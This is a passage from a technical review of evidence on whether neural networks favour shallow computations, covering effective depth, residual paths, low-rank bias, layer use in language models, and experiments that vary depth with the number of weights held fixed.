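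These preferences largely remain after training. Mingard and colleagues closely predicted how complex the functions found by training would be, using only the random-weight probabilities and the training data. But another of Teney and colleagues' experiments shows that a preference for low frequencies or short descriptions is different from a preference for few serial steps. The task was to add up a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, divide the sum by *M*, and report whether the remainder was at most *M*/2.

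ReLU networks learned the rule for *M* = 10. For *M* = 7 and *M* = 4, where the answer flips more often as the sum grows, they fitted the training data but failed on new examples. The answer depends only on the sum, so a single hidden layer with enough units can compute it for any *M*, which takes very few serial steps. The ReLU networks failed because the function's frequency was too high. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a factor that biases the networks towards more complex functions.

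The measures can also conflict. A bias towards short descriptions would favour Telgarsky's sawtooth, while a bias towards low frequencies or few steps would count against it.

### Effective depth in image classifiers

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) measures how many layers a trained network needs to separate the classes of images. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. Averaging the features of all training images in a class gives the centre of that class, and we can then assign each image to the class with the nearest centre. The effective depth is the number of the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a small fraction ε of the training images.

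The parity of two bits, *a* and *b*, is a small example. The even inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the odd ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs have their centre at (½, ½), so the nearest-centre rule can't separate them on the raw inputs. If the first layer computes ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*b* − *a*), both even inputs become (0, 0), while the odd inputs and their centre stay the same. Every input is then nearest to its own class's centre, so the effective depth is 1.

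Galanti and colleagues trained fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. In convolutional networks with eight or more hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the features from about the eighth layer on separated nearly all the training images by class, however many layers the network had. They found the same pattern on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. A network's effective depth is the first layer whose features separate the training images with an error rate of at most ε. For any fixed ε, sufficiently deep networks had almost the same effective depth.

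Effective depth increased when they replaced some of the training labels with random ones.

| Network | Random labels | ε | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers | None | 2% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers | 10% or 25% | 2% | 6 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | None | 1% | 5 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 2% | 1% | 10 |

This is some of the best evidence for the claim that networks lean towards shallow computations. A 20-layer network could fit the training data just as well by separating the classes only at its last layer, but the trained networks separated them much earlier. They could use more layers when the data were harder to fit, as they did with random labels. However, Galanti and colleagues note that training does not necessarily find the smallest depth at which separation is possible.

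It is less clear that effective depth counts serial steps. Suppose the first layer in the parity example computes *a* + *b* and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) instead. Subtracting twice the second number from the first gives the parity, so only a weighted sum remains. But the input (0, 0), which is even, is now nearer to the centre of the odd class, so this layer does not separate the classes in Galanti and colleagues' sense. Two networks can therefore compute the same function in the same number of steps but separate the classes at different layers. Galanti and colleagues stress that effective depth is a property of a network, not of the function it computes.

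### A generalisation bound from effective depth

Galanti and colleagues also use effective depth to bound the error on new data. Split the training data into two halves, train a network on the first half, and guess that it will misclassify a fraction *p* of new examples. Then give a fraction *p* of the second half wrong labels, chosen at random, and let *d*<sub>min</sub> be the smallest depth at which any network of that type could separate both halves with these labels. The bound is

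expected error ≤ Pr[*d* ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub>] + (1 + α)*p* + δ₁ + δ₂,

where *d* is the trained network's effective depth, averaged over random initial weights, and α is a safety margin. The last two terms are the probabilities that the two assumptions below fail.

Suppose the network gets a fraction *p* of the second half wrong. Its answers on that half are then labels with a fraction *p* of errors, and a network of depth *d* fits them. If fitting labels with that many random errors takes more than *d* layers, the network must be getting a fraction smaller than *p* wrong.

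- The first assumption is that the network's mistakes are spread evenly over the examples and over the possible wrong labels, and that their number doesn't depend on the initial weights. Galanti and colleagues accept that this may fail in practice. A classifier that mostly confuses cats with dogs would violate it.
- The second is that fitting more random labels takes at least as much depth as fitting fewer, with high probability.

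| Data | Actual error | Guess *p* | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75% | 5% | 105% |
| MNIST | 0.75% | 10% | 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27% | 40% | 66% |

A bound of 10% is far above the true 0.75%, but older bounds are much looser. Galanti and colleagues computed five of them for the same MNIST network. The tightest was about 3,900, and any bound above 1 is useless. The new bound also stayed at 10% for MNIST networks with 10, 12 and 15 layers, whereas the older ones mostly grew quickly with depth.

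The definition of *d*<sub>min</sub> covers all possible weights, but a practical search can miss some that would work. The estimate of *d*<sub>min</sub> can then be too high, which makes the bound look better than it is. The argument would also work for other measures of complexity that rise as labels become more random, and Galanti and colleagues suggest trying some. So even a tight bound would not show that low depth is why these networks generalise.

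### Short paths through residual networks

Many deep image classifiers are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, point out that a signal can go through each block or around it. Three blocks give 8 paths from input to output, and the 54 blocks of a 110-layer network give 2<sup>54</sup>. Over 95% of the paths in the 110-layer network go through 19 to 35 blocks.

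Measurements of the gradient along paths of each length show that the gradient on a single path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it goes through. Long paths therefore contribute almost nothing, although there are many of them. Nearly all the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

A second experiment removed blocks from trained networks. Removing almost any one block from the residual network made no noticeable difference to its error on CIFAR-10, and with 10 blocks removed the error was still only around 20%. Removing any layer from a 15-layer network without shortcuts made it no better than guessing. But each layer in that network receives input only from the one before, so removing even an unimportant layer gives the next one inputs unlike those it was trained on. The result therefore doesn't show that every layer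 performs a necessary step.

The gradient measurements concern how training adjusts the weights, not how many steps the finished network uses. Veit and colleagues' third experiment is more relevant to the number of steps. They trained a network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch of images, so no chain of computation in training was longer than 23 blocks. The resulting network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for one trained normally, which is not a significant difference. Training therefore did not need the long chains for this task. However, using random subsets of blocks may itself have reduced overfitting, which could have hidden a small increase in error from the shorter chains.

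*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives similar evidence with the number of weights held fixed. A 14-layer network with ten parallel sets of operations in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, while two 110-layer networks with the same 1.7 million weights had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. With only 8 layers, the error rose to 7.37%. But *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) finds that the mixture of paths changes during training, and concludes that very deep residual networks are easy to train and still keep the advantage of depth.

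### Low rank is a different kind of simplicity

Several researchers have found that deeper networks tend to learn features of low rank, which roughly means features that vary in only a few independent directions. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2021) uses a continuous version called effective rank, which is the entropy of the directions' shares of the total strength. Four equally strong directions give 1.39, while one direction with 97% of the strength and three with 1% each give 0.17.

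Effective rank fell as Huh and colleagues increased the number of layers from 1 to 16, both in networks with random weights and in trained ones. It also fell with several training methods, including random search, which suggests that gradient descent is not the only cause. In one test, ReLU networks had to learn a linear function of rank up to 64. Shallow networks learned it perfectly, but the fit to the training data worsened as depth and rank increased.

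Some of these networks were linear, with no activation functions. Sixteen linear layers multiply the input by sixteen tables of weights, which gives the same result as multiplying it by a single table, their product. Every function such a network can compute needs only one layer, so its bias towards low rank cannot be a bias towards fewer serial steps. The two biases can even conflict, because copying the input to the output takes no computation but has the highest possible rank.

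Rank might still be indirectly linked to depth. If features lose rank at each layer, long computations that have to keep many quantities separate will be harder to learn. But this would not discourage long computations on a single number, such as the sawtooth. Huh and colleagues claim only that the features are simple, not that the function is. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) does define a rank for functions. It finds that very deep networks trained with a penalty on large weights favour functions that can reduce their input to a few numbers before producing the output, which is a limit on width.

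Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, explain the effect in a linear model without any penalty on the weights. Suppose each layer has a fixed total weight size, spread equally over *r* directions. Multiplying *L* + 1 such layers gives outputs proportional in size to *r*<sup>−*L*/2</sup>, so concentrating the weights in fewer directions gives larger outputs. With ten classes and *L* = 10, a rank-2 solution produces outputs about 1,800 times as large as the usual rank-9 solution. Larger outputs make the network's predictions more confident, which lowers the training loss without making the classes easier to tell apart.

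Whether this helps on new data seems to depend on the task. In one experiment by Huh and colleagues, linear networks with 4 or 8 layers generalised better than shallower or deeper ones. Huh and colleagues also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, by adding linear layers that did not change which functions the network could compute. Garrod and colleagues found that lower rank generally went with worse accuracy across 45 networks trained on MNIST. These results make sense if extra layers help while they bring the rank down towards what the data require, and do harm when they push it lower.

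Factors other than depth also affect rank. Garrod and colleagues found that wider networks tended towards higher rank. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* attributes low-rank weights in networks of any depth to the penalty on large weights, and finds that small batches and high learning rates strengthen the effect. In the related problem of filling in a partly known table of numbers, *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) finds that the bias towards low rank increases little beyond three layers.

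### How language models use their layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) come closest to measuring serial computation directly. They skip one layer of a trained model and record how much the outputs of the later layers change. If a later layer builds on the skipped layer's result, its own output should change a lot. Most of their tests use Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems.

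Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what the later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less. It still affected the prediction of the next token, but had almost no effect on how the model processed tokens further along. Csordás and colleagues also read off, after each layer, the model's best guess at the next token, and found that the guess began to approach the final answer at around the midpoint. They conclude that the second half mostly refines a prediction the first half has already prepared.

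The second-half layers therefore run one after another but depend only weakly on each other. A model that ran them in parallel might give similar answers in far fewer sequential steps. Csordás and colleagues report that earlier studies had skipped, swapped or parallelised layers and found language models surprisingly robust to these changes, with mathematics as the main exception.

They also checked whether harder problems use more layers. Their depth score is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its influence on later tokens:

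*d* = Σ *l* · *e*<sub>*l*</sub> / Σ *e*<sub>*l*</sub>,

where *e*<sub>*l*</sub> is the influence of layer *l*. If two layers matter equally, layers 10 and 30, the score is 20. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. In sums with several steps, information from every number stayed in use until about the middle of the model. The later steps did not happen in later layers, as they should if each step waited for the one before.

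Each level of difficulty had only 20 examples, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The result also covers only a single forward pass, not reasoning that the model writes out.

Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the features inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one with fewer layers. Layers in the small model best matched layers at the same relative position in the large one. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers, in smaller steps. Galanti and colleagues' image classifiers instead separated the classes at about the same layer number, however many layers followed. If a language model stretches the same computation over all its layers, counting the layers in use will overstate the number of serial steps the computation needs.

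Training data also matter. Csordás and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, and in the four examples they examined, later steps of a calculation did use more layers. The effect was stronger when the models did not have to predict the text of the question, and stronger still in a model that reuses its layers. Most examples from a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics did not show this effect. So transformers can learn to use their layers in sequence, and the shallow pattern in large language models may come from what they first learn to predict.

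### The low-hanging fruit account

Vaintrob and Rimsky (2023), in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, suggest why training might favour shallow computations. Gradient descent is greedy, meaning that each step makes a small change that reduces the error immediately. A network should therefore tend to collect many small circuits that each help independently, even if a single, more elegant algorithm exists.

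To estimate the advantage roughly, suppose each parameter has two possible settings and a circuit only helps once all its parameters are right. Finding two 10-parameter circuits, one after the other, means searching at most 2 × 2<sup>10</sup>, or 2,048, combinations. Finding a single 15-parameter circuit means searching up to 32,768, although it is simpler than the two smaller circuits together. Greedy training can thus favour a solution with a longer description if it splits into useful pieces. Pieces that help independently can also run side by side, so Vaintrob and Rimsky consider their prior similar to a penalty on depth.

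Vaintrob and Rimsky tested the prediction that a network given two comparably easy ways to solve a task will learn both. Each training image combined a handwritten digit from MNIST with one of a set of patterns. The digit and the pattern always had the same label, so either was enough to classify the image. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. They could then shift the weights in a direction that disabled one skill and left the other almost intact.

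Disabling one skill did raise the error somewhat, and they explain why with a toy example. Suppose each skill is certain about 90% of images and guesses among ten labels on the rest, and their failures are independent. Both then fail on only 1% of images, and the average penalty for wrong or uncertain answers falls from about 0.23 with one skill to 0.023 with both. A greedy learner that has learned the first skill therefore still has a reason to learn the second.

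The experiment supports the prediction about parallel solutions, but it didn't test whether training prefers shallow ones. Neither recognising digits nor recognising patterns obviously needs a long chain of steps. A direct test would pair an easy shallow feature with one that takes many serial steps but is otherwise just as easy to learn. Such a pair may be hard to find.

When one feature is much simpler, networks may ignore the other completely. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar experiment in which each image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the networks relied only on the digit. In artificial data with one simple feature and several complex ones, scrambling all the complex features left accuracy perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. This is still consistent with greedy learning, because once the simple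 feature classifies everything correctly, little error is left for the others to reduce. But the paper measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs. One wide layer can supply many pieces, so these results aren't evidence about serial steps either.

Vaintrob and Rimsky add two caveats. Later circuits can use the outputs of earlier ones, so a greedy learner could build a long serial computation piece by piece, provided each piece reduces the error when it is learned. They also observed that circuits in a network learning modular addition often formed in pairs or threes, whereas a purely greedy search should find them one at a time. The first caveat agrees with Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture that gradient descent can learn a deep function only if a shallow network already gets it partly right. On both accounts, the depth of the computation a network learns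 depends on whether the intermediate stages are useful in themselves.

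## What happens to test error when only the number of layers changes?

The most direct way to test whether limits on serial computation help networks generalise is to train networks with different numbers of layers and compare their errors on new data. In ordinary networks, however, adding a layer also adds weights, and keeping the total number of weights fixed requires making the layers narrower.

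Extra layers can also make a network harder to train. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), a 34-layer classifier without shortcut connections had an ImageNet error of 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer one. It also had a higher error on the training images, so training had failed to find good weights. With shortcut connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%. Comparing test errors therefore measures generalisation only if both networks fit the training data about equally well.

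### Test loss that falls and then rises

In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021) trained residual networks (ResNets) with 10 to 100 layers, at several widths, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images until the networks fitted the images almost perfectly. With the width fixed, the loss on new images fell and then rose as they added layers. When they kept the depth fixed and widened the layers instead, this loss kept falling.

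This is the best direct evidence that limiting serial computation helps generalisation, because beyond a certain depth the shallower network did better. But the deeper networks also had more weights. Judging from the design, the widest networks had about 5 million weights with 10 layers and about 60 million with 100. The extra weights can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the width lowered the loss even though it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

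Two smaller experiments suggest that the number of serial steps may not be the explanation either. A ResNet processes an image in stages and shrinks it between them. Adding blocks to the third stage gave a higher test loss than adding them to the first, although a block adds about the same number of serial steps in either stage. However, a third-stage block has 16 times as many weights. Larger filters, which add almost no serial steps, also raised the test loss. Both changes let each unit draw on a larger area of the image.

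### The same curve in a linear model

Nichani and colleagues found a U-shaped curve even in a model where extra layers add no useful serial computation. They started from the known result that training an extremely wide network with a small learning rate is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts a new image's label from its similarity to each training image. The formula for similarity, called the kernel, depends on the network's depth.

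They then removed the activation functions, which makes the network linear at any depth. Its kernel has the form

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ Θ<sub>*ij*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*′<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the brightness of pixel *i* in one image, *x*′<sub>*j*</sub> is the brightness of pixel *j* in the other, and the sum runs over all pairs of pixels. The table Θ sets how much each pair counts.

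Suppose the images are single rows of pixels and the network averages over all positions at the end. With no convolutional layers, every entry of Θ is 1. The kernel is then the total brightness of one image times the total brightness of the other, so it ignores where the bright pixels are. Each convolutional layer with filters three pixels wide replaces

Θ<sub>*ij*</sub> with Θ<sub>*i*−1,*j*−1</sub> + Θ<sub>*ij*</sub> + Θ<sub>*i*+1,*j*+1</sub>,

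apart from an overall scale that doesn't affect the predictions. Entries that would fall outside the table count as zero, because the network pads the edges of the image with zeros.

With four pixels, the first layer raises the entry for pixel 2 with itself from 1 to 3. The entry for pixels 1 and 4 stays at 1 because both of its neighbours fall outside the table. The next table shows three other entries, each divided by the entry for pixel 2 with itself, as layers are added.

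| Convolutional layers | Pixels 2 and 3 | Pixels 1 and 3 | Pixels 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000001 | Almost 0 |

The deepest kernel compares two images pixel by pixel and ignores any relation between neighbouring pixels. At intermediate depths, the kernel compares small patches, which shrink as layers are added. Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be related, so some intermediate depth should work best.

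Nichani and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST. They computed a linear rule that fits 100 digits exactly, trained on 10 of them at a time and measured the loss on all 100. As depth increased, the loss fell and then rose. It was lowest at about the depth where Θ best matched the true rule.

The effect disappears if the network treats the row of pixels as a ring. Then no entry has a neighbour outside the table, so each layer multiplies every entry by 3 and the kernel keeps its shape at any depth. The two versions have the same number of layers and differ only in how they treat the edges.

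A U-shaped curve therefore does not by itself show that limiting serial steps helps, because the number of layers in a convolutional network also affects the scale at which the network compares images. Nichani and colleagues did not prove that this effect causes the curve in real ResNets, and they leave networks with activation functions to later work.

### More than a thousand layers, and layers dropped at random

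*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* also describes a 1,202-layer network that made more errors on CIFAR-10 test images than a 110-layer one, though both fitted the training images about equally well. The paper attributes the difference to overfitting, since the deeper network had 19.4 million weights, compared with 1.7 million in the shallower one, and the training set had only 50,000 images.

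Later work removed this disadvantage in two ways. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) changes the order of operations inside each block, so that normalisation and activation come before the weights. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, keep the original block but skip a random set of blocks for each batch of training images. Training keeps block *l* of *L* with probability

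1 − *l*/(2*L*),

so it almost always keeps the first blocks and skips the last one half the time. The 110-layer network trains with about 40 of its 54 blocks on average. On new images it uses all of them, each scaled by how often training kept it.

| Design | Error with 110 or 164 layers | Error with over 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 6.43% (110) | 7.93% (1,202) |
| Original ResNet, repeated by Huang and colleagues | 6.41% (110) | 6.67% (1,202) |
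| Stochastic depth | 5.25% (110) | 4.91% (1,202) |
| Reordered blocks | 5.46% (164) | 4.92% (1,001) |

Extra layers did much less harm when Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, and both changes made the extra layers beneficial. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the design and training.

Stochastic depth doesn't clearly support the benefit claim, even though shortening the chain during training led to fewer errors. The 1,202-layer network trains with about 450 blocks at a time, more than ten times as many as the 110-layer network, yet it had lower error. Huang and colleagues offer two other explanations for the benefit of skipping blocks. It strengthens the gradients that reach the early layers, an effect they measured. It also amounts to training many networks of different depths and averaging them, and averages of several networks usually make fewer errors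 than one.

*Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained with stochastic depth perform better when layers are skipped after training. Their blocks probably depend less on one another, so the method may create a mild preference for shorter chains of computation. It is unclear whether that preference explains any of the lower error. The method also didn't help on ImageNet, where a 152-layer network had an error of 21.98% with stochastic depth and 21.78% without it.

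### Shallow students of deep teachers

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) found that deep networks had lower test error than shallow ones with the same number of weights and the same training labels. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shallow networks generalised better. The networks were tested on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which the task is to identify the sounds. Ba and Caruana also trained shallow "students" to reproduce the scores that a deep "teacher" gave to every possible answer. The teacher was an average of nine convolutional networks, with about 125 million weights in total and an error of 18.5%.

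| Network | Weights | Trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 12 million | Original labels | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 12 million | Original labels | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer | 12 million | Teacher's scores | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer | 180 million | Original labels | 23.6% |
| One hidden layer | 180 million | Teacher's scores | 20.0% |

The student networks were trained on the same recordings as the other networks, with only the labels replaced. A network with one hidden layer and 12 million weights could therefore compute a function at least as accurate as the three-layer network's, but training on the original labels didn't produce one. So the depth limit made learning worse even though it didn't rule out good functions. Ba and Caruana add that shallow networks trained on the original labels were more prone to overfitting than deep ones, which is the opposite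 of what we would expect if limiting depth helped generalisation.

The students had an advantage, however. A label gives only the right answer, while the teacher's scores also show which wrong answers were plausible, and the teacher was more accurate than any single network. A fairer test would train deep students on the same scores. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) ran this test on CIFAR-10 in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, searching separately for the best widths and training settings at each depth. All the networks below have 10 million weights.

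| Convolutional layers | Error, original labels | Error, teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 8.25% | 7.4% |

The shallowest network gained most from the teacher, but deeper students still did better. A student with two convolutional layers and 1 million weights slightly outperformed one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million weights. Width, the amount of pooling and the area of the image that feeds into each convolutional unit all changed along with depth, so extra serial steps may not explain the deeper students' advantage.

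Students without convolution followed a different pattern. With 10 million weights and one to five hidden layers, their errors were 30.5%, 26.6%, 27.0%, 28.4% and 28.6%. Error fell with a second layer and rose with each further layer, which gives some support to the claim that limits on serial computation help generalisation. But the deeper students may just have been harder to train, and all five made more than twice as many errors as the student with one convolutional layer.

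### Compositional generalisation at a fixed number of weights

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) looked at the same trade-off in language models. They built three families of transformers, with 41, 134 and 374 million weights, and varied the number of layers within each family. As they added layers, they narrowed each layer's feedforward network to keep the total number of weights fixed, and left the attention in each layer unchanged.

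All the models first learned to predict ordinary text. Petty and colleagues measured how well they did this by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The best models in the three families had 5, 12 and 24 layers, and the single-layer models had perplexities 1.6 to 2 times as high.

They then trained the models further on four tasks that require combining familiar parts in new ways. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in the training sentences but as an object in the test sentences. Deeper models generally did better, but most of the gain came from the first few layers. Accuracy levelled off at 4 to 6 layers on one task and at 2 to 4 on two others, whatever the size of the model. Depth had a more erratic effect on the fourth task, which was turning active sentences into passive ones.

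Petty and colleagues tested whether the deeper models did better only because they had learned more about language. They stopped the deeper models' first stage of training early, when their perplexity matched a shallower model's. The deeper models still generalised better, up to about six layers. They also did better when compared with shallower models that had equal loss on familiar kinds of sentences.

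These results are evidence against the claim that limiting serial computation helps generalisation when networks are very shallow, but they give little reason to use much deeper ones. Added depth mostly helped with familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest models consistently failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training, where extra serial steps might have seemed most useful.

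Fixing the total number of weights changed the balance between attention and the feedforward network in each layer. In a standard transformer that stores *d* numbers for each token, a layer has about 12*d*² weights, with 8*d*² in the feedforward network and 4*d*² in attention. Doubling the number of layers leaves 6*d*² per layer. Attention still takes 4*d*², so the feedforward network shrinks from a width of 4*d* to *d*, and attention's share of the weights rises from a third to two thirds.

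Petty and colleagues found that performance began to worsen when the feedforward network became narrower than *d*. The decline in their deepest models may therefore have little to do with depth. The early gains could also come partly from more attention.

### The best ratio of depth to width

Petty and colleagues recall that Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a language model's loss depends only weakly on its shape, within reasonable limits. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a formula that accounts for this. For a model of width *m* with ℓ layers, trained on *D* tokens,

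loss = *a*/*D*<sup>1/3</sup> + *b*/*m* + *c*/ℓ + a constant,

where *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the data and the design. The number of weights, *N*, is about 12*m*²ℓ. For a fixed *N*, a wider model must have fewer layers, and the loss is lowest when

*m*/ℓ = *b*/(2*c*).

Fitting the formula to published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models gives a best ratio of width to number of layers of about 64. A model with 64 layers and a width of 4,096 has this ratio and about 13 billion weights.

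The loss changes very little near the best ratio of width to depth. Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the part of the loss that training can reduce. The formula alone gives nearly 7% at the two ends of that range, which is still small. For a model with 13 billion weights, the range is about 32 to 139 layers. If the formula is right, a moderate limit on depth does little harm to a language model, but doesn't help it either.

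Liu and Gore attribute the depth term to averaging. They argue that many layers make similar corrections to the same prediction, and their errors partly cancel. This fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that the later layers of language models depend only weakly on one another. If they are right, extra layers reduce the loss mostly by adding estimates to the average rather than by allowing longer chains of reasoning.

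Other recent studies disagree about how quickly depth should grow. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained 152 shapes of small language model at twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million weights. The number of attention heads and the relative width of the feedforward network also changed with the shape. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) trained 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion weights. It gives the best depth and width as functions of computing power, which can be converted to functions of the number of weights using *N* ≈ 12*m*²ℓ.

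| Study | Best depth grows as | Increase in depth for 1,000 times the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | *N*<sup>0.15</sup> | About 3 times |
| Liu and Gore | *N*<sup>1/3</sup> | 10 times |
| Sun and colleagues | *N*<sup>0.46</sup> | About 24 times |

All three find that larger models should be deeper, so none supports a fixed limit on depth as models grow. The strongest evidence here for shallower models comes from Fahim and Karim, whose 64-layer model had about 13% higher perplexity than their 32-layer model. The 64-layer model had 6.4 billion weights, 7% fewer than the 32-layer one. They also find that, at a given width, adding layers beyond a critical depth raises the loss.

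This is hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's formula, in which extra layers at a fixed width always help. By the same estimate of *N*, the 64-layer model's width was about 45 times its depth and the 32-layer model's about 130 times, so the formula predicts that the deeper model does better. The two groups used different training methods, which may explain the conflict.

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. These studies therefore measure how well each network shape learns from fresh data. They can't show whether a depth limit prevents overfitting when data are scarce.

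### Depth helps when later questions depend on earlier answers

Theorists have used in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its input without changing its weights, to study which tasks need depth. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that engineers often increase depth and width in proportion, although existing theory couldn't show that this was the best use of computing power. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) summarise the 2025 paper as showing that depth can help a transformer fit a linear rule if the statistics of the inputs vary between sets of examples, because the layers can then carry out several steps of gradient descent.

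Raj and Reddy compare models that estimate a hidden list of coefficients, θ, from noisy examples. Each model may extract *M* numbers from the examples in total. A one-layer model extracts them all at once, while an *M*-layer model extracts one per layer, so each result can determine which number is extracted next.

If the coefficients follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, depth gives no advantage. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty about θ by an amount that doesn't depend on the result, so choosing all the measurements in advance works just as well.

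Raj and Reddy then arranged the coefficients in a tree. The sign of the root coefficient determines which of two branches contains the next nonzero coefficient, the sign of that coefficient determines the next branch, and so on for eight levels. All coefficients off this path are zero. A deep model can measure the root coefficient, use its sign to choose which coefficient to measure next, and follow the path down.

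In a one-layer model, the choice of measurements can't depend on the path. The model can measure a combination of all the coefficients on a level, since only one of them is nonzero, but this weakens the signal by a factor of √2 at every level. With the noise that Raj and Reddy chose, this method can follow the path for about three levels, while the layer-by-layer method can follow it for five or six.

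Trained transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. Deep and shallow models did equally well on the Gaussian task, and deep models did better on the tree task, although not as well as the best method that Raj and Reddy could construct. Raj and Reddy also replaced a model's choices of what to measure, from a given layer onward, with choices it had made for a different path. The error rose most when the two paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. On the tree task, then, the deep model uses its layers as serial steps, and limiting depth raises the error.

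### Very deep networks in reinforcement learning

Some of the largest reported gains from depth come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals, using a method that learns which actions tend to lead to which later situations. Earlier work typically used 2 to 5 layers. Networks of up to 64 layers did 2 to 5 times as well as 4-layer networks at moving objects with a robot arm, over 20 times as well in some long mazes, and over 50 times as well on some tasks with a humanoid robot. In one humanoid maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers.

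The deeper networks' extra weights don't explain the whole gain. On three tasks, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 2,048 units, even though the 8-layer network had about a thirtieth as many weights in its hidden layers.

Depth also changed the training data, because a better robot explores more and collects more useful experience. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. Depth helped even with the same data, but only if the data covered enough of the environment.

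The gain also depended on the training method. With several standard methods, adding layers beyond four either didn't help or made performance worse. Extra layers also helped little when the networks learned from a fixed collection of past attempts, where 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate.

Most of these experiments measured success only on the training tasks, but one tested generalisation. Wang and colleagues trained networks in a U-shaped maze with starting points and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on goals farther away. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start. Those with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the hardest goal. This counts against the claim that limiting serial computation helps networks generalise, although the 64-layer networks also had about 16 times as many weights in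 their hidden layers as the 4-layer networks.

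## Is it the serial steps or the number of distinct weights that matters?

When a deeper network makes fewer errors, the reason could be its extra serial steps or its extra weights. Looped transformers can separate the two because they run the same layers several times, which adds serial steps without adding weights.

Looping allows two kinds of comparison. Researchers can run the same block more times, which adds serial steps but no weights. They can also replace distinct layers with repeats while keeping the total number of layer applications fixed, which reduces the number of weights without changing the number of serial steps. A repeated layer takes as much computation as a new one, so the first comparison also adds compute.

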